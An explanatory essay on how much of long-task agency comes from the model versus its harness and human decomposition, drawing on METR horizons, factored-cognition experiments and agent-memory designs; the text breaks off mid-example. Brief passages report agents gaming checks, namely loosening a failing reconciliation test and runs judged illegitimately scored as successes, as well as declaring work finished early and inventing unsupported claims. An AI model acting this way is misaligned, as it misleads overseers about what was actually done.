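# Whether harnesses and human decomposition can supply the agency that long tasks need

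## What long tasks demand of an AI system

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. It can answer a question or draft a letter in one go, but it cannot work on a job for three days by itself. AI systems that fix software or run experiments for hours or days combine a model with ordinary software that calls it repeatedly and carries out the actions it proposes. Engineers and forecasters disagree about how much of the ability to do long work comes from the model, and how much the surrounding software and the people who divide up and check the work can supply. The answer matters because a model that does only short, bounded tasks is built differently and raises different concerns from one that pursues a goal for days.

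### The model and the loop around it

In one call, a model receives text, up to the limit of its context window (the most text it can take into account at one time), returns more text, and stops. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop to call it again. It can write a request to use a tool, such as a database or a web search, but it cannot run the tool.

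The harness is the software around the model, and it runs in a loop. It gives the model an input made up of instructions, a list of tools and everything that has happened so far. If the model replies with a tool call, such as a database query, the harness runs it, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. In the simplest version, the loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool or the run reaches a limit on time or cost. Many writers call the same software a "scaffold". Hugging Face prefers to use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that runs the loop, but it acknowledges that product makers use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for discussing what can lie outside the model.

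The model retains no information between calls, so the harness carries information from one step to the next by storing text and feeding it back. In this limited sense, every agent already keeps its memory outside the model. Where the text is stored matters less than who chooses what to store and who works out what it means for the next step.

A harness can run a model in a workflow or as an agent. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance (read the invoice, extract the amount, file it) and the model carries out each one. An agent works in a loop, with the model choosing each action until it judges the task done. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by function, as a system that perceives, maintains state, decides, acts and adapts to feedback. This definition excludes scripts that run the same way whatever they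 encounter. The paper describes an agent as a model plus a harness, written A = ⟨M, H⟩, and divides the harness into six parts, which present observations, build the context, run the control loop, execute the actions the model proposes, store state and files, and both verify the work and enforce rules.

### How long is long

The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long people with the relevant expertise take. The horizon therefore reflects a task's difficulty rather than the system's running time. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

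To get the number, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs each AI agent six times on every task, and fits a logistic curve of success against human time. If t is the human time and p the chance of success, the curve has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β · log(h / t)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. That does not make each two-hour task a coin toss. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

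The horizon has grown fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at about sixteen hours. On the task suite that METR (2026) released in January, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

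The highest estimates are uncertain, though. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR noted on its May chart that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks and then climbs steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than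 going from 30 minutes to five hours.

METR's newest measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), address some of this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while judgment lags behind coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

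Succeeding half the time is also a low bar for a system one would want to rely on, as Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when the sixteen-hour figure appeared. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's own summary put the public frontier in early 2026 at about twelve hours for 50% success and about an hour and a half for 80%. If one logistic curve ran through both points, cutting a task to an eighth of its length would raise the odds of success from even to four to one, and 99% success would need tasks of about 44 seconds. That last figure shouldn't be taken literally, since METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would require many more very short tasks and would vary widely with the choice of method. Still, the higher success rate on shorter tasks explains why someone would want to build long work out of short calls.

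Measurements from actual workplaces are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on such work at around sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after some upward adjustment, and nine at Google, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while an expert who knows the field may need a tenth of the time. Naam allows for that and still finds gaps of 33 and 41 times between the workplace figures and extrapolations of METR's trend. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two strongest,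 on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because they could easily be divided among several people. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. METR's time horizon therefore excludes work that is trivial to split, but this does not show that the remaining work cannot be split with effort.

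### Five functions in one job

Suppose a company with 40,000 customers has to move its billing from an old database to a new service over a three-day weekend, before invoices go out on Tuesday. An AI system doing this has to plan, remember, recover from errors, keep track of the goal and know when to stop.

Planning comes first, and some of it is routine. Customer records have to be moved before invoices, because every invoice refers to a customer, and the move should be rehearsed on a copy before anyone touches the live data. Then, on the first afternoon, someone discovers that the old system records discounts as invoice lines with negative amounts, which the new system rejects. Half the plan has to change, and nobody could have planned the new half on Friday morning because the problem hadn't been found yet.

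By the second day, the record of queries and error messages has outgrown the context window, so something has to preserve what matters in it. Any database can hold a list of the batches already copied. The fact about discounts is harder to preserve because no programmer knew before the weekend that it would matter, so no one made a place for it. Somebody or something had to recognize that it was worth writing down.

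Late that night, an import stops at customer 31,000 after writing only some of the invoices in its batch. Running the batch again could bill people twice. The harness can detect the failure from an error code, but recovery requires working out what state the data are in and choosing whether to undo the batch or complete it. A three-day job has hundreds of steps where something like this can happen, so even small error rates compound.

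The goal is for every customer to owe the same amount on Tuesday as on Friday. But when a reconciliation check has been failing for hours, the quickest way to make it pass is to loosen it. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

The system also has to stop at the right point. It might declare success while 200 difficult accounts are still in the old database, or it might continue when it should ask a person, for example when two records of a debt disagree and no file shows which is correct.

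Long tasks require tool use throughout, and *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) counts it with planning and memory as the core capabilities of an agent. But a two-minute job also requires tools, while recovery, goal tracking and stopping become pressing as the job gets longer. Guo and colleagues assign planning to the model, and storing state and recovering from failures to the harness. In the billing job, the division falls within each function. Software can keep the log, catch the error code and compare the totals, but each function also requires a decision about what the log, the error or the mismatch means.

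### Who chooses the action

Sang and colleagues give the contrast a formal shape. They write π for the model's policy, that is, the probability it gives to each possible action in a given situation, and a for the action the agent finally takes. In what they call a pipeline agent,

a = f(π)

where f is logic that a programmer wrote outside the model. In the billing job, f might be a script that goes through the customers one by one and asks the model only which new field matches which old one. The script does the rest. In a model-native agent there is no f: the agent's policy is π. The model gets the goal and the tools, and developers have trained it to choose actions that lead to success on whole tasks, mostly by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). Web research has gone through both stages. Early AI search ran a fixed series of steps, expanding the query, retrieving pages and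 writing an answer, whereas OpenAI trained the model behind its Deep Research product to work out the course of the research for itself.

Sang and colleagues consider pipelines modular and fairly easy to interpret, but brittle, because a script cannot adapt to situations its programmer did not foresee. The negative discounts are an example of such a situation.

Taken strictly, neither definition fits the systems people use. Some program always has to execute the model's requests and return the results, and, as Hugging Face points out, the same model can behave very differently with different prompts, tools and memory. So f never quite disappears. Sang and colleagues also count the prompt as part of f, which would make almost every agent in use a pipeline. It seems better to treat the two formulas as the ends of a scale and ask how much of the choice of a f already settles. A better model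 changes everything the agent does if f only passes commands along, but only improves how the agent carries out each step if f fixes their order.

### Three possible answers

The question matters to forecasters because many of them express AI progress in task length. The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast progress, had AI completing software tasks of several months by now, which Naam considers far too high for real work. Either way, companies will pay for long jobs. If only models that hold a goal and pursue it can do those jobs, that demand will lead the market to produce such models, even if nobody set out to. If the harness can hold the goal instead, a model that never deals with more than a few minutes of the work could complete a three-day migration. The system as a whole would still be pursuing a goal, so some caution is warranted about how much safer this makes it,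 but the goal would be in a file that people can read and change. An old dispute over whether advanced AI would take the form of tools or agents was about much the same question of whether the model itself has to hold the goal.

There are three positions on whether the harness can do this. One, which may be called full absorption, is that it can, so the system finishes the task even though every model call is short and keeps no state. Each call in the billing job would see one customer's record or a one-page status report, and would return one answer. The view covers more than routine steps, so replanning after the discovery about discounts would also have to fit into short calls. If a person had to do the replanning instead, that person would be supplying the agency.

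With partial absorption, the harness handles storage and enforcement, and the model makes the decisions. The harness keeps the plan in a file and blocks the billing switchover until the totals agree. The model writes the plan, examines what the failed import left behind and decides what to do about it.

It may also be that the harness is only an interface that passes commands to the database and returns the output, while everything else comes from the model's training, applied to a long record of the work so far. Even then a harness remains. Guo and colleagues expect training to move planning and recovery into models and to leave open how much behavior should stay in the software.

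The three positions make different predictions. Full absorption predicts that a job which resists splitting can still be finished by calls that are each given very little of it. If the harness is only an interface, removing its planners, reminders and checkers should barely affect a strong model's performance. Partial absorption predicts worse performance in both cases. The answer may differ among the five functions, and even within one. For example, a database table can record which batches have been moved, but the model may still have to notice that a negative discount disrupts the plan, however good the harness gets.

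## Dividing the task before work begins

Before short calls can do a three-day job, somebody has to cut it into pieces that fit them. Whoever divides the billing migration must know what the pieces are, which of them depend on each other and what each one has to pass on, and most of this is what people ordinarily call planning. A system made of short calls may therefore need less planning than an agent does, or somebody else may have done the planning earlier. Which of these is true depends largely on whether people, a programmer who writes a fixed workflow, or a model divides the job.

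### Ten minutes each

Researchers tried this with people before language models were good enough. In 2018 Ought, a nonprofit research lab, was studying what it called factored cognition, the idea that people can solve complex thinking tasks by splitting them repeatedly until every part is self-contained. Someone who solves one part of a physics problem never sees the whole problem and doesn't need to know that it concerns physics.

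Interest in dividing tasks came from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers can collect many examples of what a careful person does in ten minutes, but hardly any of what a person does in ten years. They might therefore train a model to imitate ten minutes of work and combine many copies of it to do longer tasks. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagined the limiting case as an endless tree, which he called HCH. In this tree, a person with a question and a little time passes subquestions to copies of themselves, who pass smaller ones to further copies. If tasks can't be done well when divided this finely, such a system will lose to systems trained in other ways.

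*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a simple test of the idea. Buck Shlegeris suggested the test, and Goldhaber and Evans ran it with Ought from September to November 2018. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing short programs. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the puzzle and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A second player, new to the puzzle, then took over the notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

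In all, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. This low success rate is hard to interpret because the players spread their time unevenly and nobody gave the same puzzles to people working alone. The average was 72 minutes a puzzle, about what one person would need, but 15 of the puzzles never got past a fifth player. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

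The individual chains are more informative than the total. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, the players built quickly on each other's work and got the answer. On another, Pandigital Step Numbers, 41 people in a row made real progress over nearly seven hours of work, but they failed because one line of the code was wrong and was never corrected. To find the mistake, a player had to understand both the puzzle and a fairly long program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

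One of the players later said that the best turns began with a clear next step from the previous player. For a puzzle about prime numbers, for example, the step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which this player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest. At other times the player opened a ten-page document of things that people had already tried, and reading it used up the whole turn. The prime test was easy to separate from the rest of the puzzle, but only after an earlier player had done the planning by understanding the puzzle well enough to see that it needed one. In the 41-person chain, nobody ever had enough of the problem in mind at once to plan the repair.

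The players got better at handing over their work. They began to label their notes so that others could skip parts, and some spent whole turns tidying the document. Goldhaber came to think that the design of each piece of a task should start from what it must return to the person who asked for it. But Goldhaber thought the experiment settled little about factored cognition, because the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could each explain the poor results. Ought then ran experiments with trees of subtasks, in which people saw only their own branch.

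### One piece that will not divide

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took a much harsher view in 2022. A participant had told Wentworth that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one player would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans don't report this, and their account of Prize Strings suggests the opposite. But Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, had predicted something similar before anyone played. Shah guessed that on easier puzzles the fifth person might work out the answer without using the first four people's notes. For a harder puzzle, about cubes whose digits can be rearranged into other cubes, Shah expected the relay to take more than fifty times as long as one person, or about 1,500 turns.

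Wentworth grants that many problems divide well, as assembly lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products show, but he objects to relying on division in general. A method that keeps splitting a job into smaller pieces has to succeed at every split, so it fails if even one subproblem can't be divided without missing something crucial. The fact that a hundred people get more done than one doesn't answer this objection, because a hundred people can do anything one person can by letting one of them do it alone. The method works only if they can do the job without anyone doing a large share of it.

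Wentworth's evidence comes from ordinary business. A company owner who wants a contract knows little about law, and the lawyer knows little about the business, so together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who was also a lawyer would. Product designers and engineers have the same problem. People have had strong financial incentives to solve it, for centuries in the case of contracts, but Wentworth sees no good general solution.

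Wentworth made this argument against plans to solve AI alignment by decomposition, which would have to divide every problem that turns up in a large and poorly understood field. A company that wants its billing moved only has to divide that one job. If one piece is hard to divide, the company can give the whole piece to an agent that works on it for an afternoon. The job still gets done, but an afternoon of work is no longer a short, bounded call. So for ordinary jobs, decomposition is still a useful method, and the argument counts only against full absorption.

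Several people replied that an organization of AI copies would lack the faults of human ones. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and alignment, pointed out that economists explain most of the inefficiency of firms and markets by the differing interests of the people in them, and copies of one model might all have the same interests. Wentworth doubted this, having seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about twenty people where everyone was honestly trying to help. These problems arose because it is hard to know which contribution mattered. Another participant described a shared house during the covid pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other completely but wasted hours each week negotiating rules until they put a price on each unit of infection risk. With the price, they could see how much an outing cost the others, which they had not known from goodwill alone.

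Shah replied, and Wentworth accepted, that a company has to teach its way of working to each new employee, while developers who run the same model in every position need to work out a good procedure only once, so it can be elaborate. This also weakens the relay as evidence, since its players were strangers with no agreed procedure. Wentworth gave less weight to Shah's point that a tree of AI copies could grow far larger than any human organization. Human bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and Wentworth saw no particular reason to expect the trend to reverse.

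I don't want these replies to carry more than they can.

Shared interests and a good procedure don't help much with a job whose pieces affect one another. A participant with long experience of engineering teams explained why. The best fix for a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip can disappear once someone realizes that the customer needs something slightly different. Ten engineers can find such fixes because they constantly explain things to each other, until their knowledge of the project overlaps. If they are replaced with a hundred people who each have a tenth of the time, the project collapses. The billing job had the same difficulty, since the negative discounts upset the whole plan.

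Human organizations cope partly because their staff can ignore the official division of labor when it is plainly wrong. A harness can provide for this by allowing a model call to report that its piece of the task makes no sense as given. A person or system that can see more than one piece then has to revise the plan.

In a later discussion of the limits of language models, one participant proposed the term "tag-teamable" for jobs that escape these difficulties. A job is tag-teamable, however long it takes, if a capable generalist who is new to it can replace someone who has worked on it for weeks and carry on smoothly after a short talk with them or a look at their notes. The participant expected future models to manage such jobs but to struggle where progress depends on a lot of interconnected knowledge about one particular system. Copying customer records in batches is tag-teamable, because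 a newcomer needs little more than the list of finished batches. The debugging that METR has in mind as a typical long task is much less so.

Another participant pointed out that someone who already knows how a job ends may think it can be passed from one worker to the next, while the person doing it cannot tell which facts a successor will need. Choosing what to write down takes some of the same understanding that the handover was meant to make unnecessary.

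### Steps that a programmer fixes

A programmer who writes a workflow divides the job once, and every run uses that division. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, describes the common patterns. In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the previous one, and ordinary code can check the output between calls. A chain might write an outline, check that it covers the required points, and then write the document. Routing sorts the inputs, so that a refund request goes to one prompt and a technical question to another. Parallelization runs several calls at once, either on separate parts of a job or on the same part to compare the answers. In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call writes a draft and another criticizes it, and they repeat this until the draft is good enough.

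Anthropic also listed the orchestrator-workers pattern as a workflow. In this pattern, a central model reads the task, divides it into subtasks and gives them to other model calls. The term "workflow" fits badly because the programmer decides only that the task will be divided and leaves the division to the model. Anthropic suggested the pattern for software changes that touch many files, when nobody can say beforehand which files or how many. Its general advice was to use the simplest arrangement that works, and to keep agents for open-ended problems in which the number of steps is hard to predict.

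The best case for fixed steps at that time was Agentless, a program for repairing software that Xia, Deng and colleagues published in July 2024. It takes a bug report and a codebase and goes through three phases in a set order, so the model never chooses what to do next. To locate the fault, the model picks the suspicious files from a list, then reads an outline of the functions in those files, and finally chooses the lines to edit. In the repair phase, it writes many candidate patches. In the validation phase, the program runs the existing tests, along with a new test that the model has written to reproduce the bug, and picks a patch by majority vote among those that do best.

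Agentless fixed 32% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults from public software projects, at about 70 cents each. No other open-source system did better at the time, including several in which the model chose its own actions. Xia and colleagues, who built Agentless, planned the steps themselves. They could use one plan for all 300 bugs because most bug reports call for finding the fault, changing the code, and checking the change. MAKER, a later system that finished a puzzle of over a million moves by voting on each one, also relied on a rule for the whole puzzle that its designers knew before it started.

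This advantage did not last long in software repair. When OpenAI released its o3-mini model in January 2025, it reported results for two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs that people had checked. The model fixed 39% with Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's own tools, which let it edit and debug repeatedly. The harnesses differ in more than who chooses the next step, so we can't attribute the whole 22-point gap to that. But a model that can run the code, see what breaks and look elsewhere can recover from a wrong first guess about where the bug is, and Agentless doesn't allow this. The main coding products since then, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, run the model in a loop. Fixed workflows still make sense for work that follows the same steps each time, like the invoice filing described earlier.

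### When a model writes the steps

A model can also divide the task for each job, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee every job at once. Anthropic has used a separate planner agent in this way. But a plan written before the work begins is still limited to what anyone can know at that point, and a more detailed plan can make the problem worse.

In *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how detailed a plan should be. They used Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. Alibaba's model Qwen3.5-Plus wrote ten plans for each task from the task description alone, ranging from one step to ten. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, then attempted the task with each plan. The share of tasks it completed rose as the number of steps increased to six, then fell.

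The exact number is not very reliable. Wang and colleagues used 32 tasks and made one attempt per plan, so each success rate has a standard error of up to nine percentage points, and a second run could plausibly peak at four or eight. The plan was also just a numbered list in the prompt, and no software forced GLM-5 to follow it, so the experiment tested detailed advice more than a fixed workflow.

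Their explanation for the rise and fall is easiest to see in a toy version. An artificial agent has to reach a total of 100 by adding numbers, and the harness divides the total into equal goals. The agent adds between 6 and 14 at a time, gets at most four additions per goal and must land within 2 of it. With a single goal of 100, it cannot get there in four additions. With twenty goals of 5, it usually overshoots the first. It does well with goals of about 10. A division can be too fine as well as too coarse, and the right size depends on how much the agent naturally does at a time. But the toy agent fails at fine goals because overshooting counts as failure, whereas in many real workflows it would do no harm if a step also finished part of the next one.

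Wang and colleagues also ask how far into a job the prescribed steps should go. Let q be the chance that one prescribed step goes right, and r(d) the chance that the agent, left to itself, finishes a remaining job of length d. If the harness prescribes m steps of length s in a job of length L, then

P(success) = qᵐ · r(L − m·s)

Each further prescribed step leaves the agent less to do alone but adds one more thing that can go wrong. Suppose q, the chance that a prescribed step goes right, is 95%. If another step would raise the agent's chance of finishing the rest from 50% to 60%, it helps, because the overall chance rises to 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. If it would raise the chance from 92% to 94%, it does harm, because the overall chance falls to about 89%. A stronger agent reaches the point of harm after fewer steps, and in the toy version the best number of prescribed steps was smaller for stronger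 agents.

The formula assumes that steps are equally reliable and independent, which is rarely true of a job like the billing migration. The one example from a real task comes from Wang and colleagues, who had GLM-5 schedule batches of requests to a language model. They gave it either a full ten-step plan or only the first three steps, which were to read the inputs, identify the feasible sizes and select shapes that the batches could share. With the full plan, the agent kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished, but with only the first three steps, it planned the rest itself and completed the task. One run of one task is weak evidence, but it fits the billing case, where only the opening of Friday's plan held up.

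In another experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the content of the instructions mattered more than their number. A model had to describe a chart from its raw data, without seeing the picture. When they added general requirements for the analysis, the share of answers with unsupported claims rose from 20% to nearly 90%. When they added rules about respecting the limits of the data, it stayed near 35%. A model judged the answers, and there were only 18 for each number of rules, but the rise is large. An instruction written without knowing whether the evidence will be there can lead a model to make up what it was asked to report.

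### Ten thousand agents and single prompts

OpenAI's mathematics results of autumn 2026 are a test on a much larger scale. On 8 September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with the speed of a smoothly moving fluid growing without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI then spent another 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a computer could check.

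OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in some detail how people divided the work. The official problem has four versions. Two would show that the flow always stays smooth and two that it can break down, and OpenAI's staff gave the two pairs to separate groups of agents. Agents could message others in their group, run code, and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff also set some easier problems, including the same question for fluids without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe. Nearly 100 agents settled that one in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff.

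The Euler result led staff to move agents from the other Millennium problems and give them the Euler solution as a starting point. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts. Metz (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* that Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared the staff to a bumblebee carrying pollen between the groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) likewise describes autonomous agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

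The people did relatively little dividing before the work began. They split the problem by its official versions, which takes no special insight. Their more important planning decisions came later and depended on what the agents had found by then. They saw that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, and they judged that the groups should share ideas.

OpenAI has disclosed much less about how the agents divided the work among themselves. It has not said whether some agents set tasks for others, or how a group decided to give up on an approach. On Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), or about 48,000 tokens per message. On average, an agent did a great deal of work between messages. This suggests the agents worked more like a large group of researchers who report to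 each other now and then than like a tree of people with ten minutes each.

It is also unclear how much credit the agents deserve for choosing the approach. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, OpenAI's proof used the same broad approach as work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Buckmaster wrote that almost nobody else was pursuing that approach. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumors of a breakthrough. The company denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

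A month later OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and this time it had hardly divided the work. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and used on average about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's computing. The exceptions include two of the most striking results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture.

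People had steered such work much more closely at the start of the year. In February, OpenAI attempted the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge, and its staff intervened manually along the way. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged at least five of the ten attempts likely to be correct. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls the effort a "chaotic sprint" and reports that OpenAI later believed a simple prompting strategy would do better on such problems.

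If OpenAI's description of the October results is right, nobody outside the model planned these proofs, and the agent found their parts, such as lemmas to establish and cases to check, as it went. Outsiders cannot yet confirm this because OpenAI has not published the prompts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that it has not named the model either. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that claims about single prompts should count as unverified until others can repeat the results. OpenAI has released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups of results.

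The two cases also do not show that 10,000 agents were unnecessary in September. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get results on 372, so the single agent produced something worth publishing on fewer than one in ten. Mathematicians had failed to solve Navier–Stokes for some 90 years, and nobody has reported how one agent with one prompt would have done on it. Many parallel attempts may help with hard problems but not with easier ones. In both cases, though, each agent could work for a long time on a question that nobody had cut into small pieces for it, which is quite different from what full absorption requires.

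Decomposition also suits mathematics unusually well, and Wentworth was more hopeful about it there than anywhere in the physical world. One worry about large trees of workers had been that they would pass wrong answers upward because the answers were convincing, and a proof checker prevents that. Agents can also try a thousand bad approaches to a theorem without leaving anything to clean up. The billing team could let many agents rehearse the migration on copies of the data, but they would have to choose one approach for the live database, where a wrong step would change what the next agent had to work with.

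## Keeping memory outside the model

Whatever continues the billing migration on Saturday morning needs a record of what happened on Friday, and that record must come from outside the model. Memory involves storing text until a later step needs it, and also judging what to write down, what to keep when space runs out, and when to look something up. A harness can take over the storage much more easily than the judgment.

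Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a way to keep all stored memory outside the model while leaving the model to manage it. The model can ask to view, create, edit, rename or delete files in one directory. The developer's application carries out each request, using any disk or database the developer chooses. The model decides what to write in the files and which of them to open. Anthropic's software adds only a general instruction to check the directory first, record progress, and assume that the context window might be wiped at any moment.

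### Notes for the next session

The simplest store is a progress file. The agent writes down what it has done and what comes next, then reads the file at the start of a later session. This fails if the agent leaves out something important or includes too much. In Ought's relay, one programmer used up a whole turn reading a ten-page document.

Version history needs less judgment, because nobody has to decide which lines of code are worth saving. Each time an agent commits its work, a tool such as Git saves the exact state of the project's files with a short message. A later session can list the changes, compare versions, or go back to one that worked. But Git records only changes to files, so a later session will find no trace of a web page the agent read or an idea it rejected unless the agent mentioned it in a commit message.

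Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), a post by Justin Young, combines the two. Young's team asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a clone of the claude.ai website, running it in a loop that summarized the work whenever the context window filled up. The model tended to attempt the whole site at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. In later sessions, it would see how much already existed and declare the job finished.

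In the team's solution, the first session is an "initializer" that prepares the project for later sessions. It writes a script that starts the development server, a progress log, and a list of features with steps for testing each one, then makes the first Git commit. The clone's list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing at first.

Every later session runs a "coding agent". It checks which directory it is in, reads the progress log and the recent Git history, and picks the most important unfinished feature from the list. Before adding anything, it starts the server and checks that the basic site still works. It then builds that one feature, tests it in a browser as a user would, and marks it as passing. Finally, it commits the code and updates the log for the next session.

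The two "agents" are the same model with the same tools and harness, and only their opening prompts differ. The software does little more than keep the files and start new sessions. The prompts specify when to write and what kinds of things to write. A programmer can foresee these because every session will need instructions for starting the server, for example. The model still has to decide what belongs in the log. Protecting the stored files also depended partly on the model's behavior, so the team kept the feature list in JSON, a structured data format that the model was less likely to overwrite than ordinary text. Young gives no success rates, so the post shows that the design is workable but not how much it helps.

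Some of the necessary judgment can become a habit. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic engineers Prabaker and Wilson (2026) recommend that a handoff include a general description of the project and its files, and a dated log of what the agent tried, which bugs turned up, and whether each fix worked. The log matters because finished code doesn't show which approaches failed.

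### When the context window fills up

A session may also fill its context window before it reaches a good place to stop. With compaction, the harness has a model summarize the run so far, including instructions, reasoning, tool results and any earlier summaries, and the agent continues from this much shorter text. Anthropic's version does this by default at 150,000 tokens, according to the developer guide *Context engineering* (He, 2026). A milder method deletes only old tool results and leaves placeholders that record the calls, so the model can repeat them. This is fairly safe for a file that the agent can reopen, but less so for a query to a live database whose contents have since changed.

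A context reset ends the session and starts a fresh agent with an empty context window and a written handoff. Anthropic used resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it hurried to finish as it approached its perceived context limit, even after compaction. Later models did not need resets. Resets use extra tokens and time, and the new agent has only the information in the handoff and the files.

Both methods require a guess about what later steps will need. Once the harness has discarded the original text, the agent cannot return to it to correct a bad guess. Repeating the process makes this worse. *CliffCompaction* (2026) points out that each new summary usually absorbs the previous one, so the agent ends up working from a summary of summaries.

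*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how hard the guess can be. An agent was looking for the name of a yacht that a seabird had attacked in New Zealand. Its search results were full of spam pages that named the yacht as Peregrine, and one spam result also contained the words "seeker 1". Twelve models each summarized the search at this point, when nothing in the history marked "seeker 1" as the answer. Nine left it out, and the other three treated it as unimportant. In the original run, the agent found a genuine report three steps later that identified the yacht as Seeker 1.

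### What one missing name costs

Another of their cases shows what happens when a handoff note omits a fact. An agent was repairing SymPy, a mathematics library for the Python programming language. When asked to factor (x − 1)(y − 1) in a certain mode, SymPy returned x − 1 and lost the other factor. After 22 actions the agent had found the cause. One step of the calculation is supposed to remove repeated factors, by dividing the polynomial by any factor that it shares with its derivative. Here the polynomial is f = xy − x − y + 1, and the code took the derivative only with respect to x:

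∂f/∂x = y − 1

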